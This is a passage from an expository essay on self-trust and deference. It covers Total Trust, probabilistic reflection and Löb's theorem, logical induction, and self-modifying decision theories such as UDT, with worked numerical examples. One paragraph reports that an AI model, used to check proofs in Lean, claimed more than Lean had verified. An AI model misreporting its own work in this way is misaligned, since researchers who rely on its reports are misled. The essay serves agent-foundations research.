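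For the converse, suppose the choice is between two options, X and Y, and there are no ties. The judge picks X when she estimates that X − Y is positive. By Total Trust, a student who learned this would also estimate that X − Y is positive, and so would agree with the choice. The same reasoning applies when the judge picks Y. The proof for more than two options is longer.

In the original example with Ada and Ben, consider a bet on "true" that wins 1 or loses 2. The student values it at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 and would decline. Ada values it at 0.7 and would accept, while Ben would decline. If the student lets the judge choose, she wins 1 when Ada is the judge and gets 0 when Ben is, so delegating is worth 0.5. If the bet lost 10 instead of 2, Ada would decline too, and delegating would be worth the same as not betting. A judge who is only 90 per cent confident declines any bet whose possible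 loss is more than nine times the possible gain, so the judge's decision already includes the limit on stakes that the student had to work out for herself.

### Why the test has to cover quantities

A simpler rule would apply the "at least" test only to claims. Dorst had conjectured that a version of this rule, strengthened to cover what the judge thinks of one claim on the supposition of another, was equivalent to delegation. A computer search turned up a counterexample. There are three possible outcomes, and the judge's probabilities depend on which of them holds. A gamble pays 29, −3 or −13:

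| | Outcome 1 (+29) | Outcome 2 (−3) | Outcome 3 (−13) | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Judge, if outcome 1 holds | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Judge, if outcome 2 holds | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Judge, if outcome 3 holds | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The student passes the test for every claim, including claims conditional on other claims. But she expects to lose by taking the gamble, which the judge would accept whichever outcome held. She agrees with the judge about each claim separately but disagrees about the gamble, whose payoff depends on three outcomes together.

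Expecting the judge to be more accurate on a single measure is not enough either. This example simplifies one that Dorst and colleagues credit to Richard Pettigrew. The student gives a claim probability 0.2. The judge will give it probability 1 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance from the truth. On this measure, the student expects an inaccuracy of 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 for the judge and 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for herself, so she expects the judge to be more accurate. The student is then offered a bet that wins 2 if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false. The judge would always accept, because even a probability of 0.4 makes the bet worth 0.2. The student values it at 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so she shouldn't leave this choice to the judge.

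Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust matches expected accuracy only if the student expects the judge's estimates to be more accurate on every reasonable measure. They count a measure as reasonable if everyone expects their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular estimate. They acknowledge that this standard is permissive and that some philosophers accept only one measure. Anyone who accepts only one has to give up the idea that we delegate decisions just because we expect the delegate to be more accurate.

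The definition also permits trust in a badly calibrated teacher. Suppose there are four equally likely cases. In one, a claim is true and the teacher is certain that it is true. In another, it is false and he is certain that it is false. In the other two, he gives it a probability of 0.6, but it is true in only one of them. On hearing "0.6", the student should give the claim 0.5, so she does not strictly defer to him. Now suppose a bet on the claim wins 10 and loses 13. The student would decline it on her own. The teacher would accept it in three of the four cases, two of which win, so leaving the choice to him is worth (10 + 10 − 13)/4 = 1.75. She loses on average in the cases where he is overconfident, but gains more from the cases where he knows the answer.

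If she could hear his probability before deciding, she would do better still, by betting only when he was certain. That would be worth 2.5. Total Trust therefore matters most when she has to delegate before she knows what he thinks, which is also the situation that the Vingean principle describes. (For a judge whom one trusts only on a particular question, as here, Dorst and colleagues conjecture that Total Trust and delegation are equivalent, but have proved only that delegation requires Total Trust.)

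### What a trustworthy judge must be like

Finally, they describe which judges can earn Total Trust. The student's probabilities must be a weighted average of the possible judges' probabilities. Each possible judge's probabilities must also be a weighted average of the opinions she would have if she learned that she was the judge and the opinions of the other people she thinks might be the judge.

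To pass, a judge may let self-doubt move her opinion towards those of her rivals, but not past them. Ada passes in the original example. She would give "true" probability 1 if she learned that she was the judge, Ben gives it 0.2, and her 0.9 lies between the two. In the version where the judge is always wrong, she fails because her 0.2 does not lie between 1 and Ben's 0.8.

The condition also limits what a trustworthy judge can be modest about. She can doubt whether her probability of 0.9 should have been 0.8, but if she is certain of a claim, she must also be certain that certainty is the right attitude to it. This requirement resembles the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it, which Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics drop.

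A simpler test, whether the student's probability equals the average probability she expects the judge to have, does not show whether she should delegate. Strict deference implies this equality, and a logical inductor's estimates today match what it expects tomorrow's to be in roughly the same way. But in the original example the student is at 0.5 and expects the judge to be at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and she should still delegate. When the judge is always wrong, she expects an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, exactly her own probability, and she should not delegate. An agent can therefore expect no net change in its opinions and still have no reason to let its later self choose.

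### The later self as a teacher

Most of this also applies to an agent thinking about its own later judgement, because the agent is fallible, can learn from results, and is better at some subjects than others. If it expects its later self to be right 80 per cent of the time, the possible loss can again be at most four times the possible gain. Trust in oneself can also be selective. Dorst and colleagues note that we defer to our future selves about how busy we will be next month, but not about how much we should work today.

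An agent that lacks Total Trust in its later self can be led into a sure loss. Suppose the student's probability for a claim is 0.2, and that by Friday she will give it 1 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, like the judge in Pettigrew's example. Today a bookmaker offers her a bet against the claim that wins 1 if it is false and loses 2 if it is true, for a fee of 0.1. She values this at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 and accepts. On Friday he offers the opposite bet, which wins 2 if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false, and she accepts that too. The bets cancel out, so she loses the fee whether or not the claim is true. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone can set up a pair of decisions like this exactly when Total Trust fails. But this doesn't show that the student ought to trust her Friday self, because she could also avoid the loss by arranging now that she will not bet on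 Friday.

The analogy with a teacher is weaker in other respects. To begin with, the student has a standpoint outside the teacher. She can compare his answers with a textbook or another teacher's, while an agent has to read even an outside mark with the judgement it is checking. There is also a difference in what the student can coherently believe. She can decide that when the teacher gives a claim 0.9, she will give it only 0.7. She cannot do this with her own present opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a same-time version of the reflection principle, sometimes called Self-Respect:

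P(A | P(A) = *x*) = *x*.

This follows for anyone whose probabilities are coherent and who knows exactly what they are. If she thinks her 0.9 should be 0.7, her probability is no longer 0.9. Some philosophers object that the principle conflicts with impartiality, since my holding an opinion seems no better a reason for it than someone else's holding it. Whether or not they are right, an agent that knows its own probabilities automatically has Total Trust in its present self, because the judge's estimates are its own, so a reckless agent passes this test as easily as a careful one. The test is informative only when the agent doesn't fully know the judge's opinions, as when they are the agent's own later opinions or the opinions its evidence really supports.

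The next difference is shared errors. Suppose the student has two teachers, each right 80 per cent of the time, who make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are 16 times as likely to be both right as both wrong, so she can risk losing up to 16 times what she stands to gain. If the second opinion is just the first teacher repeating the same mistakes, agreement adds nothing and the limit stays at four. If half of each teacher's mistakes come from a common fault, such as an error in a textbook they both learned from, the limit is 6.4. An agent's later self usually has the same design and much of the same memory as the agent, so their agreement is worth less than agreement between two people who learned separately. Two students of one teacher also share errors, so the difference is one of degree.

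Finally, the student can stop listening to the teacher, but she cannot choose whom to listen to without using her own judgement. A person with mediocre judgement can still gain a lot from others, provided her judgement is good enough to follow what they tell her. Suppose one teacher is right 80 per cent of the time and another is right half the time, and the student picks the better one with probability 0.6. Following her pick makes her right 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent alone. Even choosing a teacher by tossing a coin would make her right 65 per cent of the time.

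### Is self-trust a kind of trust at all?

Everything so far treats trust as a matter of how reliable the source is. Fricker (2014) starts from a similar idea in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, describing self-trust roughly as a general reliance on one's natural belief-forming faculties and the beliefs they produce.

Many philosophers think that trust between people is more than reliance. When we trust a friend to water the plants, we expect her to do it partly because she cares about us, and we feel let down if she forgets. We merely rely on a clock, so we don't feel betrayed when it stops. If self-trust is only reliance on our memory and senses, it differs in kind from trust in a friend, because our memory and senses don't care about us or have obligations to us.

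The opposing view is that self-trust and trust in others are the same kind of trust. On this view, a person who investigates a question relies on herself as a whole, not only on her memory or eyesight. She can care about finding the truth, hold herself to standards in looking for it, and reproach herself when she has been careless. Supporters add that someone who treats herself this way tends to get better results than someone who merely uses her faculties.

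The two views differ less than they seem to about whether the student should delegate. If the teacher is 80 per cent reliable, the value of acting on his word is 0.8G − 0.2L whether or not he cares about her. If he cares, however, he may check his answers more carefully when he knows that she depends on them. Raising his reliability to 90 per cent would raise the limit on the loss she should risk from four times the gain to nine times. On the richer view, care may therefore be a cause of reliability, in oneself as well as in others, but a maximiser should use that reliability in the same way whatever its cause.

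### Does self-trust oblige us to trust others?

The comparison has also led some philosophers to argue from self-trust to trust in other people. Richard Foley held that we can reasonably trust our faculties without a non-circular defence of them, and that we should extend the same attitude to others. Linda Zagzebski, who takes trust to be the default position, argues that if I presume my own faculties are reliable, consistency requires me to presume the same of anyone who shares them, which includes nearly everyone.

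Foley distinguishes three attitudes to other people's opinions. An egotist never accepts anyone else's word. An egoist accepts it only when there is evidence that the other person has special expertise on the matter. A universalist, such as Foley, gives everyone's opinion some initial credit, which contrary evidence can remove.

Fricker rejects the argument from consistency. Like Alston, she defends using one's own faculties on practical grounds, because we can't have any beliefs without using them. This defence does not seem to extend to trusting other people, because the student can form beliefs without asking any particular teacher. Fricker also points out that a duty to trust others would have to apply to a specified group, and finding out who belongs to that group takes evidence.

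On her account, self-trust leads to trust in others in a more ordinary way. By using her own faculties, a person learns about the world, including that many of the people around her are trustworthy about particular topics. How their reliability compares with her own mostly doesn't matter. If she has no firm view on a question, she should accept someone's opinion if she has evidence that the person is an expert on it. She should give up a firm view only if she has evidence that the other person is more expert than she is. This position is close to the egoist's and fits the example of the student, who trusts the teacher on chemistry because of his results in chemistry.

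Zagzebski's premise is also a weaker guide to action than it looks, because a classmate may have the same faculties as the student but have skipped every history lesson. Shared faculties are better evidence of reliability when the other agent is an exact copy with the same training and information, since what the original has learned about its own reliability also applies to the copy. But the copy also makes the same mistakes, so the original has little to gain from asking it.

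## A reasoner that assigns probabilities to its own later beliefs

The student could rely on her teacher's probabilities without a proof that he was right. An agent that relied on its own probabilities in the same way might avoid Löb's theorem, which is about proof, but it would have another problem if it could describe those probabilities and always knew exactly what they were. Let G be the sentence "I give G a probability below 0.3". The agent cannot consistently give G any probability. If it gives G a probability below 0.3, it knows that G is true, so it should give G a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.3 or more, it knows that G is false, so it should give G a probability of 0.

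### Knowing one's own probabilities to within a margin

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this by giving up exact self-knowledge. Theirs is the system in which Fallenstein and Soares reported the procrastination paradox. Besides the ordinary laws of probability, it obeys two rules for every sentence A:

- If the probability of A is strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it is.
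- If the system gives any positive probability to the claim that its probability for A is at least *a* and at most *b*, then the claim is true.

The system can place its probability for a sentence within an arbitrarily small interval, but it need not know the exact figure. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.3". The rules force the probability of G to be exactly 0.3. If it were 0.29, the system would be certain that it was between 0.28 and 0.3, and so would give G a probability of 1 instead. If it were 0.31, the system would be certain that G was false and would give it a probability of 0. At exactly 0.3 neither happens, because every interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, describes the system as giving a 30 per cent chance to its probability being slightly under 0.3 and a 70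 per cent chance to its being slightly over.

The proof that such a system exists depends on showing that some assignment of probabilities meets the requirements it creates. If the probability assigned to G is below 0.3, the rules require it to be 1, and if it is above 0.3, they require it to be 0. If it is exactly 0.3, they allow any probability, including 0.3, so only 0.3 can meet its own requirement. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment meets its own requirements for all sentences at once, but it gives no method for computing one.

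### Where Löb's argument breaks down

Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for a system like this. The obvious candidate replaces "I prove S" with "I give S a probability of at least 0.8". It would state that any such system that proves "if I give S a probability of at least 0.8, then S" also proves S.

Armstrong first tried to adapt Löb's proof. Let L be the sentence "if I give L a probability of at least 0.9, then S", which corresponds to the Santa Claus sentence. The original proof uses the fact that if a system proves something, it also proves that it can prove it. The closest probabilistic version is that if the system gives L a probability of at least 0.901, it is almost certain that it gives L at least 0.9. The two thresholds must differ because the system doesn't know its own probabilities exactly. The argument therefore reaches only "if I give L a probability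 of at least 0.901, then S", which is slightly weaker than L. The proof needs L itself and can't reach it, because the difference between the thresholds can be made as small as one likes but not zero.

This shows only that one proof fails. Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the candidate theorem. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, and it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.1, and therefore not at least 0.8. A false statement implies anything, so the system proves that if it gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.8, then 0 = 1. If the candidate theorem were true, the system would also prove 0 = 1.

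By Gödel's theorem, a consistent proof-based system cannot prove that it never proves a contradiction, but this reasoner can prove that it never gives a contradiction a probability as high as 10 per cent. It can do the same for 1 per cent or any other positive figure, taken one at a time. It cannot combine these results into a proof that the probability is exactly 0, because that would be exact self-knowledge, which it cannot have. Armstrong noted that a version of Löb's theorem might therefore still hold for "if I give S any positive probability at all, then S", but he thought this harmless.

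### Permission to trust is not a reason to trust

Armstrong's result removes an objection to self-trust, but it gives the system no reason to trust itself. The system could prove the sentence about 0 = 1 only because it is never confident that 0 = 1. If it gives an ordinary claim A a probability of 0.95, it is certain that it gives A more than 0.9. Its probability for "if I give A more than 0.9, then A" is therefore also 0.95, so this instance of the universal argument is no more credible than A, the claim it was supposed to support.

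The system can also be badly wrong. The existence proof works for any consistent starting theory, including Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. So there is a system that obeys both rules and is certain of this falsehood. The rules ensure only that the system is accurate about its own opinions, as the reckless agent was when it knew its own probabilities.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed that the rules don't settle what an agent should do either. Let H be "I give H a probability below 0.1", so that H has a probability of exactly 0.1. Option A pays 10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, while option B pays 5. A seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But suppose the agent values each option by assuming that it chooses it. The rules allow the agent to be certain that it will choose B and to give H a probability above 0.5 on the assumption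 that it chooses A. A then appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it predicted. Another participant, who had met similar cases, explained that the rules need not hold when the agent assumes an action it doesn't take.

According to the post, the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved, because nobody had a computable version of the system or a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself. A simpler gap is that the system has one fixed set of probabilities, so it has no later beliefs to trust.

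### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* supplies a computable method for assigning probabilities and a sequence of dates on which to assign them. It describes a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics because it has not had time to work out the answers. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from any truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

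Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every claim. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. Traders may buy and sell at the published prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time. This means that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

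Suppose a simple program generates one new theorem each day, and each takes years to prove. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 0.8, a trader could buy one share a day and make a profit of 0.2 on each when its proof arrived. To prevent this, the reasoner must learn to price each new theorem close to 1 on the day it appears. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. Once Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he had reason to believe the next one even if he could not check it.

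The algorithm that sets the prices combines all the permitted traders into one, giving less money to traders later on the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so the trader gains nothing whichever claims are true. Such prices exist because small changes in price cause only small changes in what the traders buy. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough to limit the combined trader's winnings.

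An inductor that receives theorems of Peano Arithmetic also comes to trust Peano Arithmetic, in a limited way. For any computable function, however fast it grows, the inductor eventually becomes almost certain each day that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than the function's value for that day. But its probability that there is no proof of a contradiction of any length always stays below 1, because the theorem prover never rules out the nonstandard numbers that could code one. The soundness schema would have covered proofs of every length with a single argument.

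The inductor can handle self-referential sentences. If the sentence for each day is "my price for this sentence today is below 0.3", the price converges to 0.3. Unlike in the 2013 system, the price is an actual computed number, so anyone who calculates it precisely enough can find out whether the sentence was true. No permitted trader can predict which side of 0.3 the price will fall on well enough to profit without limit. The fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 30 per cent.

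### What the self-trust theorem states

A logical inductor's current probability for a claim matches the probability it expects to assign later, but this doesn't show that its later beliefs will be accurate, since the judge who is always wrong passed a similar test. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* makes the same point with a reasoner that gives a claim probability 0.5 and expects to "react insanely" when it learns the answer, moving to 0 if the claim is true and to 1 if it is false. The reasoner passes because its expected later probability is still 0.5.

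The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let *n* be today and *m* a later day, which depends on *n*. Let A be today's claim, taken from a list that a computer can generate efficiently, and let *p* be a probability. Then

Eₙ(*true*(A) × *high*) ≳ *p* × Eₙ(*high*).

Each term has a fairly simple meaning:

- Eₙ is the inductor's expectation today, calculated from today's prices.
- *true*(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false.
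- *high* is 1 if the price of A on day *m* is clearly above *p*, and 0 if the price is *p* or less. For prices only just above *p*, it rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

Dividing both sides by Eₙ(*high*) gives the rough result that today's probability for A, given that the later price is above *p*, is at least about *p*. This is a one-sided form of the reflection principle.

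Suppose the claim is that a long computation will output an even number. On Monday the inductor assigns the claim probability 0.5 and treats Friday prices of 0.9 and 0.1 as equally likely. Let *p* = 0.85. The expectation of *high* is 0.5, so the right side is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. On Monday the inductor must therefore assign probability at least about 0.425 to the claim being true and having a high price on Friday. Its probability for the claim given a high price is then at least about 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. The same argument works for every threshold below 0.9, which raises this bound to about 0.9. The reasoner that expects to react insanely fails this test because it assigns probability 0 to the claim being true when the price is high, so the left side is 0.

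A bet that wins 1 if the output is even and loses 3 if it is odd is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on Monday. If the inductor's owner waits until Friday and bets only if the price is 0.9, the bet is worth at least about 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in half the cases and nothing in the others. By the inductor's Monday estimate, delegating the choice to its Friday price is therefore worth about 0.3.

The theorem holds because a trader could exploit any persistent violation of it. Suppose the left side kept falling short of the right by 0.05. The trader could buy a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and the later price is above *p*, and sell *p* tickets that each pay 1 if the later price is above *p*. Together, these trades bring in 0.05. If the later price is not above *p*, all the tickets are worthless and the trader keeps the money. If it is above *p*, the first ticket becomes an ordinary share in A, which the trader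 can sell for more than *p*, enough to pay what it owes on the others. Either way the trader gains about 0.05, and it could do this repeatedly.

### Why the threshold has to be soft

A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let A be the sentence "my price for A on day *m* will be below 0.5". The inductor can work out that A is false if the price is 0.5 or more, so its probability for A conditional on such a price should be about 0. A sharp version of the theorem would require that probability to be at least about 0.5.

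The soft threshold avoids this because the later price will be extremely close to 0.5. If *p* is 0.5, a price slightly above the threshold gets almost no weight, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. If *p* is 0.49, the price counts as high whichever side of 0.5 it falls on, and today's probability for A is about 0.5, which satisfies the theorem. The inductor can still do better than its later self on such a sentence if it learns the later price exactly, because precise information about a belief, like a modest judge's exact report, can be evidence that the belief is wrong.

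A reasoner deciding whether to delegate must trust estimates of quantities as well as claims. *Logical Induction* includes a more general theorem for quantities between 0 and 1. If the reasoner conditions today on its later estimate of such a quantity being above 0.7, for example, its estimate today is about equal to the average of the later estimates in those cases, and so is at least about 0.7. This is close to Total Trust, but with soft thresholds and errors that vanish over time.

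### The guarantee has no date

The theorem is less useful to anyone relying on an inductor in the short term, because every guarantee holds only in the long run. One could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on any finite number of days, and it would still be a logical inductor. It may at some point assign probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, although it will eventually correct this.

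A program also cannot calculate when the early period will end. Suppose it could compute, for every claim and every margin, a day after which the reasoner's probability for the claim would stay within that margin of 1 if the claim was provable. It could then determine whether any given claim was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether, for some margin, the probability was still too low after the corresponding day. But no program can determine provability for every claim.

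The agent that had to decide whether to keep running for 100 choices therefore can't use this theorem to work out how often it will be right on them, since an inductor might make all of its worst mistakes in the first hundred days. The error in the inequality can also matter on a particular day. If the inductor assigns only a 2 per cent chance to a high price on Friday, an error of 0.01 could reduce its probability for the claim, given that price, from 0.85 to 0.35. The theorem is most useful for levels of confidence that the inductor expects to reach fairly often.

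The inductor's trust in its later beliefs also depends on the theorem prover, which provides something like the external check that an agent reviewing its own record lacks. Traders who spot a mistake can profit because proofs eventually show who was right. If the prover works from a consistent but false theory, the inductor will learn that theory's consequences. If a claim can be neither proved nor disproved, no proof will ever settle bets on it. The inductor can still assign sensible probabilities to such claims, but it has less reason to trust those probabilities.

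Finally, the theorem covers only beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* notes that the algorithm doesn't use its resources efficiently or decide what to think about, and that it is unclear whether the algorithm has good beliefs about what would follow from something false. An agent needs such beliefs to compare the action it will take with those it won't, and this comparison is what went wrong in the choice between options A and B. The theorem also doesn't cover changes in what the agent wants, such as the courier's loss of interest in parcels.

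### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

A heuristic estimator, which revises its guesses as new arguments arrive, may offer another route to self-trust. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* proposes that it should treat two things as unrelated until an argument shows otherwise. For example, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. This number grows without limit as N increases, so the estimator assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs, although nobody has proved this.

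The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. That is false, since one of the two numbers is always even and 2 is the only even prime. The estimator would correct itself once someone pointed this out, so its probabilities allow for chance but not for arguments it hasn't seen. This may be why Löb's argument seems not to apply, since an estimator can give a claim probability 1 and later revise that probability. But its stated confidence leaves out one of the main ways it could be wrong, so an agent deciding how much to stake on an estimate would need to allow for this separately.

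*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) tries to make part of this self-trust precise. Its guiding principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version requires the estimator's present estimate to match its estimate of what it would conclude after seeing more arguments, much like the rule of no expected net change. This requirement alone would allow the reasoner that expects to react insanely. A second property, error orthogonality, requires roughly that the estimator not expect its errors to vary with its estimates. This excludes that reasoner, because it expects to be too high whenever its estimate is high.

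The paper also distinguishes errors that the estimator itself cannot predict from errors that are unpredictable when someone checks its outputs over a known range of cases. An estimator that cannot detect its own bias could meet the first condition but fail the second, and only the second concerns its actual reliability. There is also no accepted estimator to test. The 2022 paper listed six properties that a good estimator should have but identified none that had them all. It did not require that a valid argument always improve an estimate, because some valid arguments would probably make estimates worse.

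### When one inductor should trust another

The self-trust theorem depends on the current and later prices coming from the same market, so that traders can buy at today's prices and sell at Friday's. A different inductor's prices need not be connected to today's in this way. That inductor may have learned from another theorem prover, or be at an earlier and less reliable stage.

The Hardy and Ramanujan case shows that an inductor can learn to trust an outside source if proofs eventually confirm all its claims. *Math for AI safety* mentions a related use, in which an inductor assigns a probability to another agent cooperating. An agent that requires a proof learns nothing until it finds one within its time limit, while an inductor can adjust its confidence as it searches. But it is hard for an inductor to learn this kind of trust on questions that no proof will settle.

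Demski is studying the general problem using two inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. *What comes with cheap math?* describes a project in which he and Anson Berns have been translating Dorst and colleagues' results about deference into this setting, to get a criterion of trustworthiness and then test proposed designs against it. Part of the motivation is that people may have to give AI systems feedback on moral questions they are uncertain about themselves.

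The claimed results are provisional. The two researchers worked mostly with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to check the proofs in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. At the time of the post, Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems, and he had already found several large gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified. Even correct proofs would not show that the model of trust resembles real cases. Demski says the set-up uses a naive decision theory and ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. If the second inductor predicts that a bank will fail and customers withdraw their money because of the prediction, the forecast will be accurate, but the first inductor may still have been better off without it.

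## A maximiser that could rewrite its own policy

An agent with good beliefs can still choose badly if it has a poor rule for turning beliefs into choices. One way to test a decision rule is to use it to choose between itself and its rivals. In 1971 the philosopher David Lewis applied a similar test to inductive methods, which turn past observations into predictions. Someone with an inductive method can use it to estimate how accurate that method and its rivals will be. Lewis argued that it would be unreasonable to adopt a method if, by its own estimates, a rival would be more accurate.

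In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) applies the test to decision theories. He calls a theory self-recommending if someone who used it to choose a decision theory would be permitted to choose that same theory, and self-undermining otherwise.

Critics usually attack a decision theory by finding a sequence of choices in which it does badly. Maximin, for example, picks the option with the best worst case. An agent who follows it will take 1 unit of utility for certain over a gamble that yields 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The agent will then take another certain 1 over a gamble that yields 3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. The agent ends up with 2, although the two gambles together would have yielded 3 in any weather. Pettigrew thinks such a case isn't enough to reject a theory, because a tool that fails in one situation may make up for it in others. Decision theories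 are meant to weigh some situations against others, so he uses the theory under examination to do the weighing. He also argues more directly that a self-undermining theory can't be right. If a theory is right about which options are permissible, then using it must be permissible, but a self-undermining theory implies that using it is impermissible.

Expected utility theory passes the test. Suppose an agent will face one of several decision problems, and which one it faces is not evidence about anything else. The value of adopting a rule is then the expected utility of the option it picks in each problem, averaged over all the problems. A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility in every problem, so no other rule can have a higher average.

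Pettigrew finds that many rival theories fail, including the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a cautious agent to give a good outcome less weight than its probability. Such a theory can undermine itself. Suppose the agent squares the probability of each improvement on the worst outcome. It values an 80 per cent chance of 150 at 0.8² × 150 = 96, so it prefers 100 for certain. Now suppose there is an even chance that it will face this choice, and that otherwise it will get 150 whatever it does. If it keeps its rule, it will get at least 100 with an even chance of 50 more, which it values at 100 + 0.5² × 50 = 112.5. If it becomes an expected-utility maximiser, it will have a 90 per cent chance of 150 overall, which it values at 0.9² × 150 = 121.5, so by its own standard it should change its rule.

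Nearly all the theories Pettigrew considers for agents with imprecise probabilities are self-undermining too, but many theories for agents with no probabilities recommend themselves.

A bad rule can also recommend itself. Pettigrew's example is the theory that every option is permissible, which permits choosing that theory. The rule "take the first option on the list" recommends itself whenever it comes first on a list of rules. He therefore uses the test only to eliminate theories. Even when expected utility theory passes the test, that is no evidence that the agent's probabilities are any good, because the agent uses those probabilities to compare the rules. A courier whose traffic forecasts are badly wrong will still conclude that it should maximise expected utility using its own estimates.

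### When someone responds to the rule itself

Pettigrew's version of expected utility theory assumes that the agent's options are independent of the state of the world. This assumption fails if someone else predicts how the agent will choose.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause. Taking the transparent box can't change what is already in the opaque one, so the theory recommends taking both.

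Suppose the same agent considers the problem a week earlier, before the predictor has examined the agent. If it keeps its policy of taking both boxes, it can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the opaque box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because the rewrite will cause the predictor to fill the box. By its own causal reasoning, it should pay up to $979,000 for the change. But if the predictor has already made its prediction, the agent sees nothing to gain from rewriting itself and takes both boxes.

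Demski treats cases like this as evidence against a decision theory. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his announcement of a 2025 research project on tiling, he writes that an agent design is in some sense "no good" if the agent would change itself into something that no longer fits the design. He says this requirement eliminates most existing decision theories.

Updating on evidence can also give an agent a reason to rewrite itself. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that has updated on the toss refuses. Before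 the toss, the same agent would have paid up to $45 to rewrite itself to pay after heads.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. A UDT agent responds to an observation with the action it would have wanted to take in that case before making the observation. It pays the $10, and in Newcomb's problem it takes only the opaque box. It has no need to bind itself in advance because it already follows the policy it would have bound itself to.

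### One response at a time, or all of them

Dai proposed two versions of the theory. Call the agent's complete plan its policy, which lists a response to every observation it might make. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately. On making an observation *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

E(*u* | I respond to *o* with *a*),

where *u* is the agent's utility and the expectation E uses the probabilities it had before observing anything. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

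Demski and colleagues explain the difference with a memory experiment. An agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and lets it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times and nothing otherwise. It knows these payments in both rounds.

An agent using UDT 1.1 compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice. An agent using UDT 1.0 considers only its present choice and has to estimate the other one. If it thinks the other choice will be red with probability *q*, and that its present choice gives no evidence about it, green is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars and red is worth 5*q* dollars. Red is better if *q* exceeds two-thirds. An agent that starts with *q* = 0.9 values red at $4.50 and green at $1, so it presses red.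 It does the same in the other round, so its prediction is correct but it gets only $5.

The problem arises because the two rounds look different to the agent. If they looked identical, a single response would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

UDT 1.0 would rewrite itself here if it could. Suppose a third button in the first round counts as green and also forces the agent to press green in the second. Pressing it is worth $10. An agent that does not trust itself to coordinate its choices can therefore have a good reason to control its later self, even though its estimates of that self are accurate.

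### Rewriting without changing behaviour

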